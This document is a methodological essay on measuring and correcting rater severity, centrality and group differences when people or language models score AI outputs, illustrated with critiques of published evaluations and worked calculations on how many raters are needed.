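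Thresholds can also show how individual raters use the scale. Cong and colleagues used one set for the whole panel, whereas Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater a separate set. A rater with widely spaced thresholds gives middle scores to all but very good or very bad outputs. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds therefore measures this tendency, called centrality. Thresholds in the wrong order suggest a problem with the scale itself. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found such thresholds when language models rated social media comments for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, although the models agreed closely with one another on most questions. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring categories.

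### Why a 1-to-5 score calls for an ordinal model

A score of 5 is higher than a 4, but the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 may not be the same size. A rater may give 4s readily and reserve 5s for exceptional work. Suppose one chatbot receives two 4s and another receives a 3 and a 5. Both average 4. If the top category were labelled 7 instead of 5, the categories would stay in the same order, but the second chatbot would average 5 and rank higher.

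Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, warn that treating such labels as measurements can produce false positives, hide real effects and even reverse the order of two group averages. Yet of the 527 tests they could classify in 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction, 319 assumed equal spacing between the labels. Researchers still dispute whether averaging several related items makes this assumption acceptable, but there is much less dispute about single items.

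The Rasch model avoids the assumption by estimating the thresholds. So does the cumulative ordinal model, which imagines a continuous impression in the rater's mind and a row of cutpoints that divide it into scores. Syiem and Velloso give a simple case. If impressions follow a standard normal distribution and 10% of scores are 1s, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, the value below which 10% of that distribution lies. If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67. Software estimates the cutpoints together with everything else in the model. With random rater intercepts and a logit scale, the equation is:

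**log(odds of k or lower) = cutpoint k − output effect − rater intercept**

In the cumulative model, if an output has an effect of 1.5 and the cutpoint between 3 and 4 is 0.5, a rater with an intercept of zero has a 73% chance of giving it a 4 or 5. A harsh rater with an intercept of −1 has a 50% chance. The Rasch model compares a 4 with a 3 alone, while the cumulative model compares all scores above a cutpoint with all scores below it. A bigger difference in practice is that Rasch software usually estimates a separate constant for each rater, while the cumulative mixed model estimates the variance across raters and shrinks the individual intercepts toward zero.

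In the logit version of the model, the rater variance is in squared logits, not squared points, and the residual variance is fixed at about 3.29. A rater variance of 0.82 is therefore a quarter of the residual variance, whatever the original scale was. The meaning of the random intercept also depends on the outcome being modelled. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) modelled the difference between a participant's ratings of a language model's response and a human's, from −4 to 4. Subtraction cancels the participant's general leniency, so the random intercept describes how much the participant favours the language model's responses over the human's.

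Random intercepts can also be added to a Rasch model, as Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025) did in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*. Three people, an older machine-learning system and GPT-4 each marked science teachers' written answers 0 or 1. The rater variance was 0.249 when the task was to analyse pupils' thinking and 6.343 when it was to judge how a teacher responded to pupils. In the second task, GPT-4's predicted intercept was 5.19, on the lenient side, while the other four raters' were between −0.69 and −1.60, so one outlier accounts for most of the variance. The variance alone shows that raters differed enormously but not which one to correct, which is a good argument for looking at raters individually.

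Switching to an ordinal model doesn't always change the results much. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* reran its analysis of expert ratings with ordinal models, and the differences between counselling systems kept the same direction. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) fitted both linear and cumulative models to viewers' ratings of captions, and suggests that the two should give similar results when the ratings have little skew and few scores are at the ends of the scale. Ordinal models are more likely to change the results when most outputs get top marks.

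### The overlap a correction needs

The more outputs two raters both score, the more precisely an analyst can correct for the difference in their severity. If the residual variance is 0.5, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.45 points when the raters share 5 outputs and 0.22 points when they share 20.

Indirect links give less precise estimates of the difference in severity between two raters. If the two share no outputs but are connected through two colleagues, with 5 shared outputs at each of the three links, the errors accumulate and the standard error rises to 0.77. A correction that imprecise could easily add more error than it removes. Having every rater score a common set of outputs, and dividing up the rest, avoids long chains with modest extra scoring.

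Some software can compare raters who scored no outputs in common by assuming that all outputs come from a single distribution of quality. The comparison then depends on each rater having received a fair sample, which is a reasonable assumption if outputs were assigned at random.

### A changed ranking in OpenAI's data

The most direct attempt to apply the Rasch correction to language model outputs is Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of ratings that OpenAI published. The ratings come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts by rewarding summaries of the kind people preferred. They then tested the models on news articles, which the models had not been trained to summarise. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on human-written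 news summaries, although its summaries were much shorter.

The reanalysis covers 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters, who scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "policies", the paper's term for methods of producing summaries. These include various language models, human-written reference summaries and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

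Raters agreed only modestly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everyone uses the same category, so these values partly reflect how often raters gave a 7. On accuracy, two raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time.

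Most raters' severities were close to zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale and stood out clearly from the rest of the panel.

The paper compares three ways of ranking the policies: raw averages, a partial credit model (an ordinal model without rater terms) and the many-facet Rasch model. Leaving aside the human-written summaries and the copied sentences, the top of the ranking changed as follows:

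| Analysis | Leading models, best first |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | T5 (a Google model trained on news summaries); the 6.7-billion model trained on news summaries; the 6.7-billion human-feedback model |
| Partial credit model | T5; the 6.7-billion human-feedback model |
| Many-facet Rasch model | the 6.7-billion and 1.3-billion human-feedback models; T5; the 6.7-billion model trained on news summaries |

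In the Rasch analysis, the two human-feedback models also beat the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking misrepresented the models because lenient raters had scored some policies too high and harsh or central raters had scored others too low. They point to rater 10's influence on the scores of the larger human-feedback model.

### Whether the corrected scores are comparable

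If the ranking is right, raw averages led readers to the wrong model. But there are reasons to doubt that severity caused the change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so their severity should largely cancel out when policies are compared. Part of the change also appeared before the analysis included any rater terms. Under the partial credit model, the larger human-feedback model had already overtaken the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries. That reversal must come from replacing points with logits or from rounding the averages, as the partial credit model required.

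A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model to each policy, so each fit needs its own zero point. Centring output quality on zero would give all 19 policies the same average and make them impossible to rank, so the natural choice is to centre the raters' severities. Each policy's quality is then measured relative to the average severity of its own raters.

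Suppose policies A and B both have a true quality of 1. Two raters with severities of −0.5 and 0.5 score A, and two with severities of 0.5 and 1.5 score B. A's raters average zero, so centring leaves A's estimated quality at 1. B's raters average 1, so centring changes their severities to −0.5 and 0.5, and the model has to lower B's quality to 0 to keep the same predicted scores. B then looks one logit worse than A only because its raters were harsher, which is the distortion the model was supposed to remove.

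If the same people scored every policy about equally often, the 19 fits have nearly the same zero point, but severity also affects all the raw averages about equally and can't explain why the ranking changed. If different people scored different policies, severity could distort the raw ranking, but the separate fits wouldn't correct it. Neither case supports the claim that removing severity revealed the true order. Centrality or raters who were harsh on particular policies may have contributed to the change, but separate fits are a poor way to test for either.

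Fitting each policy separately also left little data for each fit. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters, or about 20 per policy. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 links, so a typical policy had few links beyond the minimum. In addition, a summary with a 7 on every criterion has no finite quality estimate under ordinary maximum likelihood, so the software assigns it a value by convention. With so many 7s in the data, such conventions could affect the order of the best policies.

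Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding a term for each policy, but the model couldn't be estimated. That is expected if every summary also has its own free quality term. Each summary belongs to one policy, so raising a policy's term and lowering the quality terms of all its summaries by the same amount leaves the predicted scores unchanged. But a joint model doesn't need a policy term. An analyst could fit all 19 policies together, with one severity per rater, and average the estimated summary qualities within each policy. This assumes that a rater is equally harsh on every policy. The paper's severity estimates do vary by policy, though many of them are based on few scores.

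Other researchers have taken more care to put separate fits on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol compared a hate speech scale based on human ratings with one based on language models' ratings, shifting one scale so that the two matched on a single question. In another analysis, they fixed the values for comments and questions at those estimated from human ratings and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds. Cong and colleagues fitted people and language models separately, then together in a single statistical model, and their main conclusions held.

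Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept and ask for larger samples. Their evidence about the raters is stronger than their ranking of the policies, since the same raters were lenient or severe across policies. That evidence would justify retraining rater 10, but it doesn't establish that the human-feedback models wrote better news summaries than T5.

### Fixed effects, random effects and standardised scores

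A team that wants to adjust its scores has simpler options than a Rasch model. It can add a fixed effect for each rater, add random intercepts, or standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. When everyone scores the same outputs, all three remove leniency from a comparison between models. Random effects then differ from fixed effects mainly in shrinking the estimate for each rater. The methods differ much more when raters have seen different outputs.

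| Method | What it removes | What happens if raters scored different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | each rater's full estimated severity | models are compared only through raters who scored more than one of them |
| Random effects | a shrunken estimate of that severity | some severity may remain in the comparison, but so does some of the real difference |
| Standardising | each rater's average and spread | real differences between the raters' sets of outputs disappear too |

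Suppose Ana scores only model X and gives it an average of 4, and Ben scores only model Y and gives it an average of 3. Standardising each rater's scores gives both models an average of zero, which would remove a real one-point difference along with any difference in leniency. Fixed rater effects make the comparison impossible, because no rater scored both models. A random-effects model keeps the one-point difference but gives it a large uncertainty. If the rater variance were 0.222, as in the previous section's worked example, leniency alone would give the difference a standard error of 0.67. The scores don't allow a firmer conclusion, and this is the most useful of the three results to report.

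Random effects assume that a rater's leniency is unrelated to the quality of the outputs that rater received. If harsh raters tend to get one model's outputs, shrinkage leaves some of their harshness in that model's average. Fixed effects don't need this assumption, so they are safer when a team suspects that raters were assigned in a way that violates it and has enough raters who scored several models.

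Unlike the other two methods, standardising removes centrality. The central rater's scores of 3, 4 and 5 and the deserved scores of 1, 4 and 7 both become −1, 0 and 1. But standardising treats every narrow spread as a habit of the rater. One rater's scores of 4, 4, 4 and 5 and another's of 1, 1, 1 and 5 become identical, even if the first rater really saw four good outputs and the second saw three terrible ones.

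*Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine* (Cao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows where standardising is and isn't appropriate. Five language models wrote rehabilitation plans for each of 48 patients in both Chinese and English, and a published expert plan served as the benchmark. Of the six specialists who scored the plans, four scored the Chinese ones and two scored the English ones.

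To measure agreement, Cao and colleagues standardised each specialist's scores and then computed a consistency-type intraclass correlation, which was 0.75 for the average of all six specialists. Differences in leniency don't affect this type of correlation, so standardising could only change the result by making the raters' scores equally spread out. The 0.75 therefore measures agreement after each rater's personal use of the scale has been removed, and it doesn't apply to the raw scores. Cao and colleagues also treated a model's Chinese and English plans for the same patient as one plan with six ratings, although the two groups of specialists read separately generated texts.

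Standardising sets each specialist's average score to zero, so the Chinese and English plans would have come out equal on average even if one set was worse. For the main comparisons, Cao and colleagues sensibly returned to the raw scores, with random intercepts for specialists and patients and a fixed effect for language. Each specialist had scored all six plans for every patient, so leniency could hardly affect the ranking of the models. Grok-4 ranked first with 4.31, against 3.56 for the expert plans.

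Some differences remained that no correction could explain. The two specialists who read English rated the expert plans significantly higher than Claude Opus 4's, while the four who read Chinese did not. The cause may be the language or the specialists themselves, and the data can't separate the two because nobody scored plans in both languages.

### Language models as raters

Automated judges make severity easier to study because every judge can score every text. Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the most severe 189 below, yet all 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and rescaling the spread of its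 scores as well reduced it to 154. Calibrating on only ten essays reduced the error to 167. Adjusting for severity cannot remove the remaining error, which comes from disagreement about particular essays and includes any errors in the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration and 10% afterwards, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

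## The case for keeping rater differences as information

Correcting for severity assumes that all raters are trying to measure the same thing and that some score too high or too low. This assumption is reasonable when raters check a drug dose against a guideline. It is harder to defend when they judge whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe or offensive, because the same reply may affect raters differently, and a safety evaluation ought to measure those effects.

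Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a person writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 raters, all in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. If Black raters judged many conversations this way, a severity correction would class them as harsh and adjust their ratings until the two groups agreed on average. But Homan and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects generations of racist violence against Black Americans. If so, the correction would hide that the reply harms some users more than others.

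The argument also applies to usefulness. A nurse who has to carry out a chatbot's advice may find it less useful than a doctor who only has to agree with it.

Research on AI-generated images gives some direct evidence that people differ in how content affects them. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced the DIVE dataset, for which raters judged how harmful they found each image and then how harmful others would find it. Demographic groups differed less on the second question than on the first. If some groups only used the scale more harshly, the gaps should be about the same on both questions. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports higher average harm scores from women than from men, and suggests that women and non-White raters may have been more sensitive to the kinds of images that more often depicted them.

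### Testing for group differences

Analysts can test this view by adding the raters' characteristics to the random-effects model and checking how much of the rater variance they explain. In lme4 notation, the two models to compare are:

```
score ~ 1 + (1 | output) + (1 | rater)
score ~ profession + (1 | output) + (1 | rater)
```

Suppose two nurses have intercepts of −0.6 and −0.2, and two doctors have intercepts of 0.2 and 0.6. The first model measures each rater from the overall mean, so the rater variance is 0.8/3 = 0.27. The second model includes a profession term, so it measures each rater from their profession's average, which is −0.4 for nurses and 0.4 for doctors. Each rater is 0.2 from that average, so the rater variance falls to 0.16/2 = 0.08, which means profession explains 70% of the original variance. With four raters, a drop this large could easily happen by chance, so analysts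 also test whether the model with profession fits significantly better.

The second model has to keep the rater intercept, because a hundred scores from one harsh nurse are not independent evidence about how nurses score. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) used a model with random intercepts for annotators and tweets, and found no significant effect of gender on how people labelled the tweets.

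A profession term raises or lowers all of a group's scores by the same amount. The claim that people are affected differently usually implies something more specific, that groups disagree about some outputs and not others. An interaction between group and content tests this. The analyst can also allow the effect of content to vary from rater to rater:

```
rating ~ group * harm + (harm | rater) + (1 | conversation)
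```

Here `harm` is an expert's judgment of how harmful the conversation is. The term `(harm | rater)` gives each rater a slope as well as an intercept. One rater may call nearly every extreme conversation unsafe and nearly every benign one safe, while another with the same average hardly distinguishes between them. Correcting each rater's scores by a constant can't make the two agree.

### 252 raters and 1,340 conversations

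Homan and colleagues were early to apply these models to chatbots. Their 252 raters, from the United States and India, judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation, which gave 101,286 pairs of rater and conversation. The outcome was safe, unsure or unsafe, so they used a cumulative ordinal model.

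The paper's null model contains only random intercepts for raters and conversations. The appendix lists their standard deviations as 2.329 for raters and 2.439 for conversations, but in a table of exponentiated estimates. Taking logarithms gives 0.85 and 0.89, on a scale where the residual standard deviation is 1. Raters then account for about 28% of the variance, conversations for 32% and the residual for 40%. This roughly agrees with the 59% that the paper attributes to raters and conversations together, while the printed values would imply more than 90%. If an average rater has a 50% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a rater one standard deviation more sensitive has an 80% chance, and a rater one standard deviation less sensitive has a 20% chance.

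Some of this variation may come from how Homan and colleagues combined the answers. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about each conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole rating unsafe. This rule can turn a small difference in caution into a large difference in the final rating. Across 20 questions, a rater with an independent 1% chance of flagging each one would call 18% of conversations unsafe, while a rater with a 5% chance would call 64% unsafe.

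The intersectional model adds race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection, and includes interactions between race or ethnicity and the other variables. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe than older ones. In a version that included expert ratings of harm, Indigenous raters' chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points.

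Homan and colleagues conclude that race has no clear effect by itself and matters only in combination with other traits. This contradicts their simpler model without interactions, in which South Asian raters were more inclined than White raters to say "unsafe" by 1.12 units, more than one standard deviation of the rater intercepts. The race coefficients look weak in the intersectional model because including interactions makes each one describe only a reference group, such as men with a college degree. The models have no term for country, so part of the South Asian difference could be a difference between raters in India and the United States.

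The findings about Indigenous raters are based on ten people. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval is 0.8 to 15.7.

It is hard to tell from this study how much rater variance demographics explain. The null model can't be compared directly with the demographic models, because they seem to leave out the 44 raters who didn't report their race. Adding the interactions to the demographic models reduced the rater variance by about 19% in the full data and 7% in the conversations with expert harm ratings, but both figures are very uncertain.

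Allowing raters their own slopes improved the model's score for predicting new ratings by 39 in the conversations with harm ratings, compared with 6 for the racial interactions. The average slope was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across raters, so nearly everyone reacted to harm in the same direction, but some reacted about twice as strongly as others. The slopes had almost no correlation with the intercepts, so raters who called many conversations unsafe were no better or worse than others at separating the extreme ones from the benign.

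### How much demographic groups explain

Later studies have mostly found that groups differ, but that membership of a group says little about an individual rater. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They fitted the null model to each one, then added either demographics or "cultural zones", which are groups of countries with similar values in an international survey. The rater variance fell as follows:

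| Dataset | What people rated | Fall with demographics | Fall with cultural zones |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| PRISM | chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | possible hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| D3 | possibly offensive text | 0.8% | 5.2% |
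| CREHate | possibly toxic text | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Severity | harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

The average fall is about 5% for each set of predictors. The largest figure, 18.4%, comes from a nested dataset in which each culture rated its own images, so the images may explain some of it. Without that dataset, the average for cultural zones is about 3%. After Saakyan and colleagues accounted for demographics, cultural zones still improved the fit significantly in six of the eight datasets. But they found clear interactions between culture and demographics only in D3, the largest dataset and the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone.

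In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Rater traits, including psychological measures such as empathy and moral values, explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when traits could interact with one another. These are shares of the total variance, not just the rater variance, so they look smaller than they would in the table above. If raters accounted for a quarter of the total, for instance, 2.3% would be about 9% of the rater variance. Traits also changed how much weight people gave to particular kinds of harm, such as harm to children, but these effects were small.

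In *Who and What?* (2026), the only rater characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity labels were attitudes to the item, such as whether the rater thought a post should be removed. This fits the finding that individual reactions matter more than group membership. But wanting a post removed is close to judging it toxic, so the result doesn't explain much.

Most rater variance remains after the usual group labels are in the model. A team that replaces each rater with a demographic category would therefore lose most of the information it wanted to keep. Treating the remaining variance as error would also be wrong, because two women of the same age and country can hold different views about what is offensive.

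A small average effect can still hide large disagreements about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that only one group would probably judge unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets. One was a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from more traditional countries considered it harmful, but none of the eight from secular countries did. A group needed only three raters to count, so some such items will appear by chance, and a stricter threshold reduced the share to about 3%. But a panel from a single group of countries could miss these items, however closely its members agreed.

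### Doctors and nurses in Hong Kong

Raters' profession may matter more than their demographics when they would use the output in their work. Wong, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control*, tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp on 30 infection-control scenarios from a Hong Kong hospital. Two kinds of prompt would have given 180 outputs, but Gemini failed to produce 15. Eight doctors and eight infection-control nurses, half of each group senior and half junior, scored all 165 remaining outputs on five criteria worth up to 10 points each, without knowing which model had written which output.

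The mixed-effects models for the first kind of prompt included the language model as a fixed effect and random intercepts for evaluator and scenario. Evaluators accounted for 29.9% (conciseness) to 47.8% (coherence) of the variance, and scenarios for less than 3% on every criterion. The rest was mostly residual variance, which includes real differences between individual outputs because the models had no output intercept. For coherence, the evaluators also agreed poorly about which outputs were better. The consistency intraclass correlation was 0.41 for the average of all sixteen evaluators, which implies about 0.04 for one evaluator, so a single coherence score depended far more on who gave it than on the text.

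The total scores differed sharply by profession:

| Evaluators | Average total out of 50 |
|---|---:|
| Senior doctors | 42.42 |
| Junior doctors | 35.23 |
| Senior nurses | 32.08 |
| Junior nurses | 32.03 |
| All doctors | 38.83 |
| All nurses | 32.06 |

Doctors and nurses differed by 6.8 points, nearly twice the largest gap between models (3.58 points, between GPT-4.1 and Gemini). A hospital that asked only its doctors would conclude that the advice was good and miss the nurses' much greater doubt.

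The size of the professional gap is less certain than the article suggests. Wong and colleagues report a standard error of 0.26 for each profession's average, which is too small for eight people who differ this much. The confidence intervals they give for the three models imply that evaluators' intercepts have a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that spread, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be roughly 2.5 to 11 points, rather than the published 6.3 to 7.3. The same rough calculation suggests that profession explains around 40% of the rater variance, much more than demographics explained in the safety datasets. But with sixteen evaluators from one region, the true share could be far from 40%.

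Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors checked whether the advice was broadly consistent with guidelines, while nurses asked whether it would work in practice. If they are right, a correction that raised the nurses' scores to match the doctors' would remove a warning given by the people who would have to follow the advice. The models made practical mistakes. For example, GPT-4.1 advised that a patient carrying drug-resistant *Acinetobacter* bacteria didn't need a single room, which contradicts standard policy.

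But the published comparison doesn't test this explanation, because it adds the scores for the five criteria together. A gap mainly in actionability would support the explanation, while an equal gap on every criterion, including coherence, would look more like ordinary leniency.

### Separating viewpoints from mistakes

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable. They first flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or took an unusually short or long time, and then inspected those raters' answers by hand. A large rater variance doesn't rule out careless raters, because someone who answers "safe" to everything without reading has an extreme intercept and increases the variance, just as a person with unusual but sincere views does. Treating disagreement as a reason for suspicion also puts people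 with minority views at particular risk of exclusion, although the manual check offers some protection.

Repeated items provide better evidence, because a careful person with a settled view should give much the same answer twice. Large differences between a person's answers therefore reveal little about their values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one PRISM rater had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms data, they compared each person's ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

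Removing inconsistent raters can change the result, however. Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because less consistent raters had judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the ratings. But the difference may arise partly because people who rate nearly every prompt above 90 have little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency will therefore tend to favour raters who see harm in nearly every prompt.

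Raters can differ consistently without holding different viewpoints. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that stable tendencies of individual annotators, and stable patterns of agreement between them, accounted for more of the disagreement in its case study than ambiguous items did. This rules out random noise as the main cause, but a habit of marking everything down would also be stable. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters may consistently interpret a criterion differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In that case the team should clarify the rubric before drawing conclusions about anyone's values.

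A pattern shared within a group is harder to attribute to carelessness, since careless people have no reason to make the same choices on the same items. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses this idea in a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence while allowing the correct label to differ between groups. The model can discount a spammer without discounting a whole group that disagrees with the majority. But a whole group can still make the same mistake. If all eight doctors had overlooked the single-room rule, their agreement would not have made GPT-4.1's advice safe.

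The most direct check is to ask the raters. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own and each other's explanations. They found errors of their own in 188 of the 500 items. Rejection by other annotators affected 258 items, but it is weaker evidence of error because a majority may reject a reasonable but unfamiliar interpretation.

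Most of these checks require individual scores labelled by rater. Losing the labels also makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models. In one comparison, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored which ratings came from the same person and 0.045 when it accounted for this.

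Wong and colleagues have published their anonymised ratings, so other researchers could check whether the gap between doctors and nurses is widest for actionability and for the outputs with practical errors. They couldn't use the ratings to test whether each evaluator was consistent, because nobody scored the same output twice.

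## Whether a few raters can reveal the rater variance

The Hong Kong infection-control study used sixteen evaluators, which is a large panel for this field. Most of the clinical comparisons described so far used three to six raters. A panel of three to six can produce thousands of scores, but it provides only that many rater intercepts for estimating how much leniency varies in the population of raters.

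### Why more scores add little

Xie and colleagues' three rheumatologists each scored 140 texts on 13 items, for a total of 5,460 item scores. With so many scores, an analyst can estimate quite precisely how lenient each of the three is, but more scores from them would not show how lenient a fourth rheumatologist is. Ekvall and Bottai (2025), in *Uniform inference in linear mixed models*, derive a general version of this limit. In a crossed design, the effective number of observations for estimating variances is the number of levels of the smallest crossed factor, which in most evaluations is the number of raters, rather than the total number of scores.

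Suppose each rater scores enough outputs to make the noise in the raters' averages negligible. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of raters, and if intercepts are normally distributed it follows the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared normal draws. For R raters, the quantity

**(R − 1) × observed variance of the averages / true rater variance**

has a chi-square distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. With three raters, it falls between 0.051 and 7.38 for 95% of panels. The 95% range for the true standard deviation therefore runs from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times the observed one.

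| Raters | Lower limit (multiple of the estimated standard deviation) | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

If three raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard deviation across the whole population of raters could be anywhere from 0.26 to 3.1. No standard deviation on a five-point scale can exceed 2, so three raters are too few to give a useful upper limit on the variation in leniency. The range extends further above 0.5 than below it because three raters' averages often fall close together by chance. In 22% of panels of three, the standard deviation of the averages is less than half the population's.

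In the Hong Kong study, the intercepts appeared to have a standard deviation of about 5 points out of 50, but with sixteen evaluators the plausible range for that standard deviation is roughly 4 to 8 points. With a panel of 252 raters, as in Homan and colleagues' study, the limits would be within about 10% of the estimate.

### How real differences lead to an estimate of zero

With fewer outputs, noise in the raters' averages also affects the estimate. The estimated rater variance is zero whenever the rater mean square is no larger than the residual mean square, which can happen even when raters really differ.

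Take three raters who all score the same 30 outputs, with a residual variance of 1 and a true rater standard deviation of 0.32 (a variance of 0.102). The expected rater mean square is 1 + 30 × 0.102 = 4.07, and the expected residual mean square is 1. The observed ratio of the two mean squares, divided by 4.07, follows an F distribution with 2 and 58 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the ratio between two independent estimates of the same variance. The observed ratio is below 1 if the draw from the F distribution is below 1/4.07 = 0.246, and with 2 degrees of freedom in the numerator the probability has a simple formula:

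**1 − (1 + 0.246/29)^(−29) = 0.22**

About 22% of such studies would therefore produce a boundary estimate. The same calculation for raters who are all equally lenient uses 1 in place of 0.246 and gives 63%. Larger panels separate the two cases better:

| Raters (30 outputs each) | Chance of a zero estimate if raters are equally lenient | Chance if their standard deviation is 0.32 |
|---:|---:|---:|
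| 3 | 63% | 22% |
| 5 | 59% | 9% |
| 9 | 56% | 2% |

With three raters, a rater variance estimate of zero is weak evidence that the raters are equally lenient, because it is only about three times as likely when they are as when they differ by a third of a point. With nine raters, it is about thirty times as likely. Having the three raters score 300 outputs would cut the chance of a zero estimate when they differ by that much from 22% to 3%, but their estimate would remain as imprecise as the first table shows.

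A zero variance estimate can also come from the analysis. Leaving out the output effect can cause one, as the example of raters A, B and C showed. *Testing the need for a random intercept*, a University of Geneva memo (2024), points out that centring or standardising each person's scores before fitting the model makes every person's average zero, so the estimated variance of the intercepts is also zero. A zero rater variance is therefore not a finding if the scores were standardised by rater.

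Occasionally the rater mean square is so far below the residual mean square that chance is a poor explanation. Verbeke and Molenberghs (2003), in *The Use of Score Tests for Inference on Variance Components*, note that a model can allow a negative variance if it represents negative correlation within a group, as among littermates competing for food. Ratings could show the same pattern if a team told its raters to give equal numbers of high and low scores, since this would force their averages together. Software that doesn't allow negative variance estimates hides this pattern.

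### Testing whether the variance is zero

In balanced data, the F distribution also provides an exact test. If raters are equally lenient and the residuals are normal, the ratio of the mean squares follows the F distribution. For raters A, B and C, who scored four outputs, the ratio was 1.000/0.111 = 9 with 2 and 6 degrees of freedom. If the three were equally lenient, the chance of a ratio at least this large would be (1 + 2 × 9/6)^(−3) = 1/64, or 0.016. When some scores are missing, the test remains exact if the analyst fits outputs and raters as fixed effects and checks whether the rater terms reduce the residual variation by more than chance would.

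An exact test can still miss real differences between raters. With 30 outputs and a rater standard deviation of 0.32, the rater effect is significant at the 5% level in 47% of studies with three raters, 66% with five and 87% with nine.

The Wald test, which divides the estimated variance by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, works badly with few raters. In a balanced crossed design, the standard error is always more than √(2/(R − 1)) times the estimate. With three raters, the standard error is therefore larger than the estimate, so the ratio can't reach 1, even if one rater gives only 1s and another only 5s. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a ratio of 1.96, which is impossible with fewer than nine raters. Readers can also mistake the standard deviation that lme4 prints beside each variance for this standard error. It is the square root of the variance,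 but the University of Geneva memo calls it a standard error.

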